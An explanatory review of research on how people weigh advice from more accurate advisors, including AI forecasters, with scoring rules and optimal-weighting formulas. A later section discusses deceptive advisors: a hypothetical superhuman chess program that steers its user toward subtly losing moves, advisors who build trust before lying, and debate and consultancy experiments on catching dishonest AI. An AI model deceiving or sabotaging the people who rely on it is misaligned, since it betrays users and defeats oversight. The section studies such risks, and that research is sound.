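# How people adjust their deference when an advisor clearly outperforms them

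## How advice-taking is studied and what makes an advisor better

Advice-taking means using an answer from someone or something else to make a decision. Psychologists call the person who decides the "judge" and the source of the answer the "advisor", which may be a colleague, an expert or a computer program. Deference means giving the advisor's answer weight because of its source, up to adopting it outright. When the advisor is clearly more accurate than the judge, some deference is sensible, but how much is harder to settle because even an excellent advisor makes mistakes and the judge may know something the advisor does not. Calibrated deference matches the advisor's reliability, both overall and for the kind of case at hand.

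### The judge-advisor experiment

Much of the evidence comes from a single experimental design, the judge-advisor system, which researchers usually trace to a 1995 paper by Sniezek and Buckley. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a typical version with 30 undergraduates. Each student estimated the dates of 15 historical events from the past 300 years, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. A computer then repeated the questions, showing the student's first estimate next to an advisor's. A student who had dated the canal's opening to 1905 might see that "advisor K" had answered 1830. The student then typed a final answer and was free to ignore the advice, adopt it or settle somewhere in between.

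The computer drew the advice at random from 50 real estimates that other people had made in an earlier study. Students earned one shekel (about 30 US cents) for each final estimate that was more accurate than average, which gave them a reason to use the advice well. They never saw the correct answers.

The first estimate is essential because without it, a researcher looking at a final answer of 1870 could not tell whether the judge had moved toward the advice or had believed in 1870 all along. Yaniv's students also answered privately and did not have to justify themselves to anyone, which removes some ordinary motives for sticking to a stated opinion, such as saving face. But the setup is somewhat artificial. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* that most of these studies do not involve advice in the strict sense,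 because nobody offered the opinion in order to help.

The same procedure works with a machine as advisor. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, showed 89 people displays of blue and orange pixels and asked them to estimate the proportion of each colour. Participants then saw a bot's recommendation and gave a second estimate. After every trial they saw the true proportion, so they could gradually learn how good the bot and they themselves were. Yaniv's students had no such opportunity. Studies differ a great deal in whether judges had any way of knowing that the advisor was better, so this is worth checking in each case.

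### Weight of advice

The standard measure is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the judge ends up covering:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge guesses that a jar holds 100 coins, the advisor guesses 160, and the judge settles on 124. The judge's estimate has moved 24 of the 60 coins toward the advisor's, so the weight of advice is 24/60, or 0.4. A judge who keeps the first estimate scores 0, one who adopts the advice scores 1, and one who averages the two scores 0.5.

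The formula is undefined when the advice and the first estimate are identical, and its result is hard to interpret when the judge moves away from the advice or overshoots it. (A final answer of 76 coins would give −0.4.) Such cases are uncommon. In Yaniv's study, the final estimate fell between the first estimate and the advice more than 95% of the time.

Different patterns of advice-taking can produce the same mean weight. A mean of 0.3 might describe a judge who always moves 30% of the way toward the advice, or one who ignores the advice on 70% of trials and adopts it completely on the other 30%, a possibility that Love and colleagues take from earlier work by Soll and Larrick. Some researchers therefore plot the whole distribution of weights.

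The measure also misses changes in confidence. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) found that judges who received advice close to their own estimate often left that estimate unchanged but became more confident in it. The measure gives this advice zero weight, even though the judges used it as confirmation.

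### Yes-or-no decisions, under-reliance and over-reliance

When a decision doesn't allow a compromise between the judge's first answer and the advice, as many don't, researchers count how often the judge switches on trials where the two disagree. If they disagree on 40 questions and the judge switches on 10 of them, the switching rate is 0.25. Researchers learn little from trials where the two agree, because a judge who keeps the same answer may or may not be deferring.

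*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used this version with AI advice. Participants read a profile of a person, made a two-way prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then read the AI's prediction with a written explanation, and predicted and rated their confidence again. The second rating helps distinguish judges who were wholly persuaded from those who were only just persuaded, since both would switch their prediction.

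When judge and advisor disagree on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, exactly one of them is right. Under-reliance means keeping one's own answer when the advisor was right, and over-reliance means switching when the advisor was wrong. Numerical advice is nearly always off by some amount, so for estimates the terms mean giving advice less or more weight than its accuracy justifies.

An error on one case does not show that the judge's general approach was mistaken. A judge who always follows an advisor that is right 95% of the time will accept wrong advice on 5% of cases, but may have no better policy available.

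### Egocentric discounting

Judges in these experiments tend to stay too close to their own first answer. This is usually called egocentric discounting, a term that goes back to Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. In Yaniv's study of historical dates, the advisors were slightly more accurate than the judges, with average errors of about 50 and 56 years, so roughly equal weighting would have been reasonable. However, the mean weight of advice was 0.27. In the Suez question, for example, the canal opened in 1869. If a judge guesses 1905 and the advisor says 1830, the midpoint is within two years of the truth, but moving 27% of the way toward the advice gives about 1885.

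Discounting means giving advice less weight than it deserves, so a low weight alone does not prove it. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter that reviews this research, compares two extremes. Advice from a random number generator deserves no weight, so any movement toward it is excessive. When the advice comes from an expert, a judge who weights it equally with their own estimate is already discounting it. Studies of clearly superior advisors are close to the expert case, so a weight of 0.5 is too low in them.

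Researchers still dispute why people discount advice. Yaniv proposes that judges know the reasons behind their own estimates but cannot see the reasons behind the advisor's. This fits his finding that students who knew more history, and so presumably had more reasons to draw on, gave advice less weight than those who knew less (0.20 against 0.33). *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) is also broadly consistent with this explanation. Participants estimated the calories in various foods with the help of other people's estimates, but about half saw a letter in place of the food's name and so could form no opinion of their own. These participants weighted the estimates more evenly and were more accurate, with an average error of 66 calories against 76 for those who knew the food.

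Trouche and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. They asked people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them their answers again alongside another participant's. For one question in the first experiment, participants saw an arbitrary number presented as their own answer and their real answer presented as someone else's. About three quarters of the 99 participants reported noticing nothing. If people were relying on their actual reasons, this group should have favoured the "advice", since they had used those reasons to reach it. Across all four experiments, people instead favoured whichever number they believed to be theirs.

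One could reply that people make up reasons on the spot for whatever they take to be their own view. Trouche and colleagues found that time pressure did not reduce the discounting, which is evidence against this. The test is fairly indirect, though, because a made-up reason may not take long to find.

Another proposed explanation is anchoring, the tendency to keep later estimates close to a number already in mind. People who first consider whether Mount Everest is higher or lower than 2,000 feet give far lower estimates of its height than people who first consider 45,500 feet. The judge's first estimate may act as an anchor in the same way. But anchoring usually fades quickly, while judges still discount advice after several other tasks. *Context of advice* treats the idea as refuted by a 2004 experiment in which Harvey and Harries changed the labels on forecasts. Judges gave somebody else's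 forecast more weight when the experimenters presented it as the judges' own, which anchoring on their original number cannot explain.

The remaining explanation, that judges believe they are better than their advisors, is only partly right. Soll and Mannes found in 2011 that judges did overrate themselves relative to their advisors, but that the discounting persisted when the analysis allowed for this.

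*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence. Participants judged the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisors, which were on average about as accurate as the participants. In one experiment, 46 people had to work out from feedback how good each advisor was. In the other, 43 people also read a description of their own accuracy and the advisor's before each block of trials. The mean weight given to advice was 0.36 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second, compared with 0.5 for equal weighting. Overconfident participants discounted advice more than others did, so self-regard plays some part, but participants on average still gave advice too little weight when they had correct information about who was better.

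None of the three explanations is sufficient alone. Trouche and colleagues suggest that discounting is an evolved default: other people's interests rarely match one's own exactly, so it is safer to be wary until they show signs of competence and honesty. This is plausible, but the artificial advisors in the dot experiments had no interests of their own, so the explanation works only if the habit carries over to them. Whatever the cause, a published accuracy record is unlikely to be enough to make people give a better advisor as much weight as it deserves.

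### Three senses of "outperforms"

An advisor may be better than the judge on average, on the kind of case at hand, or on every case. Suppose an advisor and a judge examine the same 100 X-rays, 80 of adults and 20 of children, with the following invented results.

| | X-rays | Advisor right | Judge right | Only the judge right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 80 | 78 | 55 | 1 |
| Children | 20 | 12 | 15 | 5 |
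| All | 100 | 90 | 70 | 6 |

Overall, the advisor gets 90 answers right and the judge gets 70, but the judge is better on children's X-rays. Even on adults' X-rays, where the advisor is strongest, the judge correctly reads one that the advisor gets wrong. A judge who followed the advisor on adults and relied on personal judgement for children would get 93 right, more than either gets alone. To do this, the judge would need to know how accuracy differs between the two groups, which can't be learned from the overall scores.

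Real advisors show the same pattern. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, had students estimate the distances between European capitals, with earlier participants as advisors. The judges were off by an average of 64% and the advisors by 43%, yet the advisors were more accurate in only 56% of cases. Most of their lead came from avoiding extreme errors. The worst advisor was off by an average of 146%, compared with 458% for the worst judge.

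### From Meehl's formulas to present-day machines

Research on when to follow a more accurate source owes much to the American psychologist Paul Meehl. His 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared two ways of making predictions from information about a person. A clinician weighs the facts informally, using training and experience, while a statistical method combines them by a fixed formula. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and in every one the formula did at least as well, although many of the formulas were not the best a statistician could have devised. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review article with the same title, credits Meehl with bringing the question to the centre of applied psychology and with showing, against many objections, that it was a real one.

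Later research found much the same. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes the preface Meehl added in 1996, which cites a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of existing studies) by Grove and colleagues. Of 136 studies from many fields, no more than 5% favoured the clinician, and the rest either favoured the formula or were ties.

These results are also averages, and Meehl himself allowed for exceptional cases in which a clinician should overrule the formula. The studies compared clinician and formula as competitors and did not examine what a clinician does after seeing the formula's answer, which a judge-advisor experiment can measure.

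Machines now outperform experts in a much wider range of work than before. Chess programs play better than any human, and software matches or beats doctors in parts of medicine. Love and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AI could outperform people in many tasks, and it has moved ahead in more since. They also described tasks in which people and AI each had an advantage, including an image classification task where people were more accurate on some pictures and the AI on others.

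## Checking that an advisor is better, and that it is honest

A judge who could grade every answer an advisor gives would have little need for the advisor. Evidence that the advisor is better therefore has to come mostly from sources other than the judge's opinion of its answers, such as later events, a contest or a mechanical check. In forecasting, for example, the outcomes eventually become public, and anyone can compare them with the written forecasts.

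### Scoring a track record

Suppose an advisor gives an event a 70% chance and the event doesn't happen. The forecast may still have been good, since three in ten such events should fail to happen. Telling a good forecaster from a bad one takes many questions and a scoring rule, which turns each forecast and its outcome into a number.

The most obvious rule gives forecasters the probability they assigned to whatever happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the scoring guide of a platform that runs forecasting contests for people and AI systems, shows why this fails. Someone who has to forecast whether a fair die will land on six should answer about 17%. That answer earns 0.72 on average, but an answer of 5% earns 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under a "proper" rule, forecasters can do no better on average than to report what they actually believe. Metaculus builds its scores on a proper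 rule called the log score:

log score = ln(probability given to the outcome that happened)

A forecaster who gave the outcome 100% scores 0, and the score falls further below 0 the lower the probability they gave. Confident errors lower the score sharply. Moving from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the score if the event happens and subtracts 2.3 if it doesn't.

Raw scores also depend on how hard the questions are. As Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) points out, a perfect hit rate is unimpressive if the questions ask whether the sun will rise. Metaculus therefore also calculates a peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and those of everyone else who answered the same question. If only two people forecast an event that happens, and one gave it 80% and the other 70%, the first gets a peer score of 100 × (ln 0.8 − ln 0.7),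 or about 13.

How much a peer score tells a judge about an advisor depends on who the advisor competed against. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an AI forecaster that came 33rd out of 1,130 in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to everyone, which put it in the top 3%. But it also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast most often, which is below the middle. A judge can therefore be fairly sure that this system is better than a casual forecaster, but learns much less about whether it is better than a committed forecaster they already consult.

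### Professional forecasters against AI systems

A head-to-head contest removes some of this ambiguity because both sides answer the same questions. Metaculus has run several between professional forecasters with strong records and AI bots, which research questions and submit forecasts without human help. One typical question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. The organisers combine ten professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and do the same for the ten best bots. They choose the bots by their results on other questions, so a bot can't be selected because it got lucky on the shared ones. They also hide the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them.

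*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question in each season. Zero would mean that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
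| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

With two competitors, a 20-point gap is roughly the difference between forecasting 70% and 57% for an event that happens. A 0.26-point gap is the difference between 70% and about 69.8%. A judge therefore had good reason to prefer the professionals in mid-2025, but that reason had almost disappeared by summer 2026.

The summer result does not prove that the two teams are equally good. The p-value was 0.935, meaning that a gap at least this large would be very common between equal teams, but small real differences could also produce it. Wilson's spring analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), put the plausible range for that season's score between −4.87 and 2.37, based on 99 questions. The professionals did better on 64% of those questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were ahead on questions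 with numerical answers and behind on the rest, although only 21 questions in that comparison were numerical. Even a contest with 99 scored questions and expert organisers may not show which of two good advisors is better, and finding out which is better at a particular kind of case takes many more questions.

A judge should also check that the advisor they can consult is the one that competed. Few people consult a team of ten bots, so individual rankings are also relevant. When Wilson ranked everyone individually for the summer season, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

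AI systems have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, the open contest. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes one of these systems, reported that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer contest and AI systems held five of the top ten places. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems finished first and second. These results don't contradict the near-tie against the professionals, because the two contests used different questions and opponents.

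### Records that borrow someone else's skill

An advisor can earn a good score by copying a good source. ForecastBench, another forecasting test, takes half its questions from prediction platforms and shows forecasters the probability each platform's users had already settled on. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

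Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts all came from July 2024, from people working mostly alone and with little chance to update. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute had itself listed the age of the human forecasts as a caveat. Good Judgment also pointed out that forecasts from the AI model GPT-4.5 had a 0.994 correlation with the market probabilities it was given, which could mean that the model was largely repeating them.

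In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting the market price unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had been given. None demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests, although the leading AI system and the superforecasters' median forecast came close. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 70.9.

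A judge who can look up the market price gains nothing from these models' worse copies of it, though their overall scores alone would make them look like useful advisors. The relevant comparison is with whatever the judge could consult anyway. Metaculus guards against such copying by hiding the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions.

### Past outcomes, checked proofs and agreement

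Most advisors have no scored record, so people rely on how earlier advice turned out. But they usually see only the result of the option they chose. A patient who recovers after following a doctor's advice might have recovered without it, and one who ignored the advice never learns whether it would have helped.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed people learning from outcomes in two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. Before each round, teams chose two AI teammates that they knew only by nickname. The order in which teams picked the systems came to match the systems' actual performance fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.76 in the in-person tournament and 0.57 online (1 is a perfect match). However, the online figure was not statistically significant, and each tournament had only eight systems to rank.

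On questions where the first player to buzz in answered for the whole team, teams could also "mute" an AI that kept giving wrong answers. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, but in hindsight 73% of these decisions came later than they should have. So informal observation can work when feedback is quick and clear, as in a quiz, but people may not act on it until the advisor has made several damaging mistakes.

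A judge can accept a computer-checked mathematical proof without knowing the advisor's track record. The advisor writes the proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks that every step follows from the last, so the judge doesn't have to understand the proof or trust whoever wrote it. The judge still has to check that the formal statement means what it appears to mean. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers (which can't be negative), so a correct proof about "subtraction" may not prove what the reader had in mind. The method also works only for questions that people can state formally. A proof can establish that a bridge design satisfies certain equations, but not that those equations describe the river accurately.

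Agreement among advisors is easier to get, but its value depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose two advisors are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they will both be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree they are right in 64 of 68 cases, or 94%. If one copies the other, their shared answer is right 80% of the time, the same as one advisor's alone.

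Gor and colleagues found that agreement was the teams' main reason for changing an answer in the quiz tournaments. It accounted for 54.8% of revisions, and every revision made for this reason was correct. That record is a little misleading, because when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one of their own more than 10% of the time. Many of the systems also used the same language models, which makes shared errors more likely.

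A judge's own opinion can also distort the count. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other offered the right one, teams failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. They seem to have treated the agreement as confirmation, even though the AIs were more accurate than the players on average.

Adding more advisors doesn't necessarily help either. In the summer Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots.

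### Judging quality without a record

When people know nothing about an advisor's accuracy, they rely on what they expect from that type of advisor. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested this with transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed which contestant was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The AI was right on 20%, 40% or 60% of the transcripts, depending on the group, while random guessing would be right on a third. Only some participants knew the AI's accuracy.

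The best AI improved people's accuracy whether or not they knew how good it was. The worst one made people significantly less accurate than they had been alone, but only when they weren't told how accurate it was. The researchers attributed this to participants overestimating how well the AI could detect lies. A general belief that AI is capable therefore helped people only when the system was good, and without a record of its accuracy they couldn't tell whether it was.

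People also look for signs of quality in the answer itself. In the second part of each quiz round, the teams in Gor and colleagues' study agreed on an answer, then saw two AI answers with explanations and confidence scores before making a final choice. The researchers measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI was right and whether the players chose its answer.

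The best predictors of a correct answer included whether the AI had understood the question (76% accuracy) and whether its reasoning was coherent (72%). The best predictors of the players' choices included more superficial features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations (70%) and how closely its wording resembled the question (66%). Only one feature was among the top six predictors of both: whether the explanation rested on specific evidence from the question. The players' final answers were still right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for their first guesses. But the difference between the two sets of predictors suggests that an advisor could become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, for instance by quoting more.

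The AI systems' stated confidence did little to help teams choose between answers. When teams gave confidence as their reason for a choice, they were right only 52.3% of the time. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. The systems ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best, so the exact figures may not hold for newer models.

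To decide whether an advisor is better, a judge also needs a fair idea of their own ability. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logical reasoning questions with advice from an AI system. Participants who overestimated their performance tended to rely on the AI too little, and a tutorial helped to correct this. The researchers linked the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of less competent people to overrate themselves.

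In the more recent quiz results, however, the teams that best balanced the two kinds of reliance error had middling quiz skill. At least one strong team relied on AI too little, and strong teams were especially prone to keeping a wrong answer when one AI agreed with it. Results from only nine teams are suggestive at most, but they fit the explanation that people who are usually right have less practice at noticing their mistakes.

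### Why ability doesn't establish honesty

A mechanic may be excellent at diagnosing faults and still recommend a repair that the car doesn't need. The evidence discussed so far concerns whether an advisor can give good answers, and most of it is weak evidence that the advisor is trying to. A track record supports trust in future advice only if the advisor's aims stay the same, and a dishonest advisor can build a good record by being accurate until lying would benefit it. Agreement among advisors is weak evidence of honesty if they are working together. A computer-checked proof is the exception, because it is valid regardless of its author's aims.

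Deception gets harder to detect as the gap in skill grows. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, using an experiment they proposed but did not run. In it, a chess player receives advice from a program far stronger than any human. The program's goal may be for the player to win or to lose, and the player knows only the probability of each.

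A program trying to make the player lose can't suggest obvious blunders, because the player would stop following its advice. It would look for moves that seem good but turn out to be bad several moves later. The stronger it is relative to the player, the more such moves it can find, because the player can't see far enough ahead to spot them. The best move sometimes looks strange to a human, so good advice may look as odd as sabotage. Explanations don't show whether a program is honest, because a dishonest program can give any explanation that an honest one can.

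The deceiver runs some risks. If the opponent fails to exploit a bad move, the player may spot the trick, and good advice given to earn trust may leave the player in a position strong enough to win without help.

A judge should sometimes follow an advisor that is probably dishonest. Miller and colleagues imagine a prize behind one of several doors and an advisor who knows which one. If there are ten doors and a 20% chance that the advisor is honest, following the advice wins at least 20% of the time, while guessing wins 10%. Chess is different because an ordinary player already has a reasonable chance of winning, which bad advice could reduce.

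### Deception Chess

In 2023, members of the online forum LessWrong tried a version of this with people as the advisors. They played only two games, in which a weak player faced a computer opponent with help from three stronger players, one honest and two secretly trying to make the weak player lose. The organisers wanted a small model of a person who depends on more capable AI systems, some of which may be deceptive.

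Zane (2023), in *Deception Chess*, describes the first game, in which Zane was the honest advisor. The player, Alex, was at roughly 800–900 on the US Chess Federation's rating scale, and the advisors were at about 1500–1600. With a gap of 700 points, the stronger player should win nearly every game. The opponent was a chess program that Zane put at 1200–1300. Alex won, but afterwards gave a 70% chance that Aphyer, one of the deceivers, was the honest advisor.

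Alex mostly tried to judge each move on its merits and avoid risky positions, and didn't set out to identify the liars. This worked well enough, and Alex found it much easier to assess a suggested move than to think of one. But the deceivers also made the task easier. Both suggested mostly good moves in the first half of the game to win trust, and the computer then played so badly that Aphyer never got a chance to exploit that trust. Aphyer once invented a worry that Alex's queen might get trapped, to put Alex off what looked like the best move. Later computer analysis showed that the danger was real, so the lie had probably saved Alex from a serious mistake. Zane honestly recommended a sacrifice late in the game, but the others found it too suspicious to accept.

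Max, the player in the second game, was new to chess and lost. His three advisors had ratings of about 1900 on Chess.com, which aren't directly comparable with the federation's ratings. The opponent was a program with a somewhat inflated Chess.com rating of 1400. On move 22, a deceptive advisor called Blake told Max to capture a rook with a knight. Conor, the honest advisor, insisted that this was a terrible blunder. Max was short of time and took the rook. White then captured his queen and checkmated him twelve moves later. Max said afterwards that he had been sure Blake was lying, but hadn't realised that there were two liars.

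The organiser blames time pressure most, but also notes that the advisors could discuss only a move or two ahead with such an inexperienced player. Beyond that, they had to appeal to general principles, which made it harder for Conor to show why his advice was better.

Readers disagreed about what the game showed. Max had twice misunderstood chess notation and played a move he may not have intended, and some readers thought that this and the short time limit spoiled the test. They argued that a beginner who keeps making such errors would lose even with three honest advisors, so the defeat is weak evidence about deception. Another commenter replied that confusion and haste are part of the problem being studied, because people who depend on far more capable advisors will often misunderstand the basics, and a good advisor should anticipate this. The first group's objection is stronger if the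 game is meant to test whether lying caused the loss, but Max's confusion belongs in a test of whether an honest expert can rescue a novice from bad advice.

Two informal games can't settle either question. The second game had a different player, different advisors and a different opponent, so the wider skill gap is only one possible reason for the different result.

### Experiments with non-expert judges

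Controlled experiments have studied the same problem in larger groups. In Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges answered questions about a story they could not read. Two AI debaters who could read it argued for opposing answers. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without help.

A single dishonest advisor is more dangerous. In a set-up called consultancy, experimenters assign one AI an answer to argue for. The answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always agreed would be right on only half the questions. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Khan's team found judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. The debate format may have helped because a second capable advisor had a reason to expose the first one's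 errors. In the chess game, Conor tried to expose errors in this way and failed, though he had to persuade a hurried beginner and faced two opponents.

Recchia and colleagues studied a more ordinary situation, in which the advisor is usually right and has not been told to deceive. In their first study, 192 people answered difficult two-way questions after talking to a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them. Half first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on questions where the AI was wrong, but not overall. In the second study, participants searched the web to check the AI's long answers, and one group also got research guidance from the same AI. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, including the wrong ones.

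The team also re-examined a more encouraging experiment from 2022 by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI had outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the AI were less likely to answer correctly. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but this is also what one would expect if people could rarely catch the AI's mistakes by questioning it, and did well by answering the questions they knew and deferring on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the AI doesn't, and Recchia and colleagues expect its benefit to shrink as AI systems improve.

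## Working out how much weight the advice deserves

Once a judge has good reason to think an advisor is honest and more accurate, the right weight for the advice depends on how large each one's errors usually are and how similar those errors are. When the answer is a number, a short calculation gives the weight that minimizes error. Yes-or-no questions need a different calculation because the judge can't choose an answer in between.

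### The best weight for an estimate

Suppose a site manager and a computer model both estimate how many days a building project will take. The manager, who is the judge, combines the two:

final estimate = (1 − w) × judge's estimate + w × advice

Here w is the weight of advice. The value that makes the average squared error as small as possible is

w = (σh² − ρσhσa) / (σh² + σa² − 2ρσhσa)

σh (sigma, with h for human) is the typical size of the judge's errors, and σa is the typical size of the advisor's. One can estimate either from past projects by squaring each error, averaging the squares and taking the square root. ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two sets of errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and approaches 1 as they rise and fall together more closely.

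The formula comes from the average squared error of the combined estimate, which is

(1 − w)²σh² + w²σa² + 2w(1 − w)ρσhσa

The first term is the judge's own error, which counts for less as w rises. The second is the advisor's error, which counts for more, and the third is the effect of errors they share. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero and solving gives the best weight. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the formula simplifies to σh² / (σh² + σa²), which Bednarik and Schultze (2015) derive in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*. Because the formula uses squared errors, the weight rises quickly with the gap in skill. For example, an advisor whose errors are half the size of the judge's should get a weight of 0.8.

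Now suppose the manager is typically off by 20 days and the model by 5. If their errors are independent, the best weight for the model's estimate is 400/425, or 0.94, and the combined estimate is typically off by 4.85 days. That is barely better than the model's 5 days, so the manager would lose very little accuracy by ignoring their own estimate. They would lose far more by giving it too much weight. A manager who moves only 40% of the way toward the model's estimate is typically off by about 12 days.

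Shared errors raise the best weight further. At a correlation of 0.25, it is 375/375, or 1. This happens when the manager works from the same information as the model, repeats its errors and adds unrelated ones. Their estimate is then a noisier version of the model's and adds no information. At a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 1.08, which would mean moving slightly past the model's answer, away from the manager's own. Few people could measure the correlation well enough to justify that, so fully adopting the advice is a sensible upper limit.

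All of this assumes that neither source tends to err in one direction. *When is a crowd wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) gives a more general condition for when a combination beats an individual, which allows for such bias and for shared errors. If the model's estimates were 10 days too short on average, its typical error would rise from 5 days to about 11, and the best weight with independent errors would fall from 0.94 to 0.76. A manager who knew about the bias could add 10 days to each of the model's estimates and restore the weight to 0.94.

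### When averaging stops being wise

Few people know these quantities precisely, so researchers also compare simpler strategies. Averaging gives both estimates equal weight. It requires no knowledge of who is better, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Choosing means using only the estimate that seems better.

Soll and Larrick compared these two strategies in 2009 with their PAR model, named for the probability that the judge detects who is better, the difference in ability, and the redundancy of the two sources' information. In Bednarik and Schultze's summary, averaging works better in most situations, but choosing works better when the difference in ability is both large and easy to see. A shared bias also favours choosing, because averaging can't remove it.

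The table shows what happens as the judge gets worse while the advisor's typical error stays at 5. It assumes independent errors and no bias.

| Judge's typical error | Best weight on advice | Error with best weight | Error after averaging | Error after adopting advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 7.5 | 0.69 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 8.7 | 0.75 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 5 |
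| 20 | 0.94 | 4.9 | 10.3 | 5 |

Averaging stops being better than adopting the advice when the judge's errors are about 1.7 times as large as the advisor's (three times as large when squared). If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the threshold drops from 1.7 to 1.5. The ratio was about 1.5 for the students who estimated distances between European capitals, so averaging would have been a reasonable policy for them, although a few extreme errors make the comparison rough. The site manager's errors are four times as large as the model's, so averaging produces twice the error of copying the model.

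Weighting advice by the right amount is always at least as good as the other two strategies, but the judge has to know how much more accurate the advisor is. Bednarik and Schultze calculated that weighting is fairly robust to mistakes about this difference. If the judge's errors are 50% larger than the advisor's, for example, weighting still beats averaging when the judge over- or underestimates the difference by half.

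Choosing one answer beat weighting the two only when the gap was large and the judge knew who was better but badly underestimated the gap. Many people with a clearly superior advisor are in this position. In the building example, the model's squared errors are one sixteenth of the manager's. A manager who believed the fraction was three sixteenths would give the model a weight of 0.84 and have a typical error of 5.3 days, slightly worse than the 5 days they would get by adopting the model's answer. The manager would have to believe that the model was less accurate than they were to justify a weight of 0.4.

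Relying on a single advisor risks picking the wrong one. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) gives the example of the forecaster Sohn, who did better than his peers in the second half of 2005. His forecasts for the first half of 2006 ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation. Someone who relied on him alone because of one good half-year would have done badly, and averaging his forecasts with others' would have reduced the error. A judge should therefore adopt an advisor's answers outright only when there is strong evidence that the advisor is better.

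### When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question

Suppose a person is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and an advisor on 95%, and their errors are independent. They can disagree in two ways:

- The advisor is right and the person is wrong: 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285
- The person is right and the advisor is wrong: 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035

They therefore disagree on 32% of questions, and the advisor is right in 0.285/0.32, or 89%, of those cases. This is lower than the advisor's usual 95% because the person's disagreement is weak evidence that the advisor is wrong. The person should still switch to the advisor's answer.

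If a is the advisor's accuracy and h is the person's, the general formula is

chance that the advisor is right, given disagreement = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

The result is above one half whenever a is greater than h. If the person knows nothing else about the question, the best policy is therefore to follow the more accurate source every time, even if its lead is small. Someone who switched to the advisor's answer on a random half of the disagreements would be right on 82.5% of questions, which is better than their own 70% but worse than the 95% they would get by always switching.

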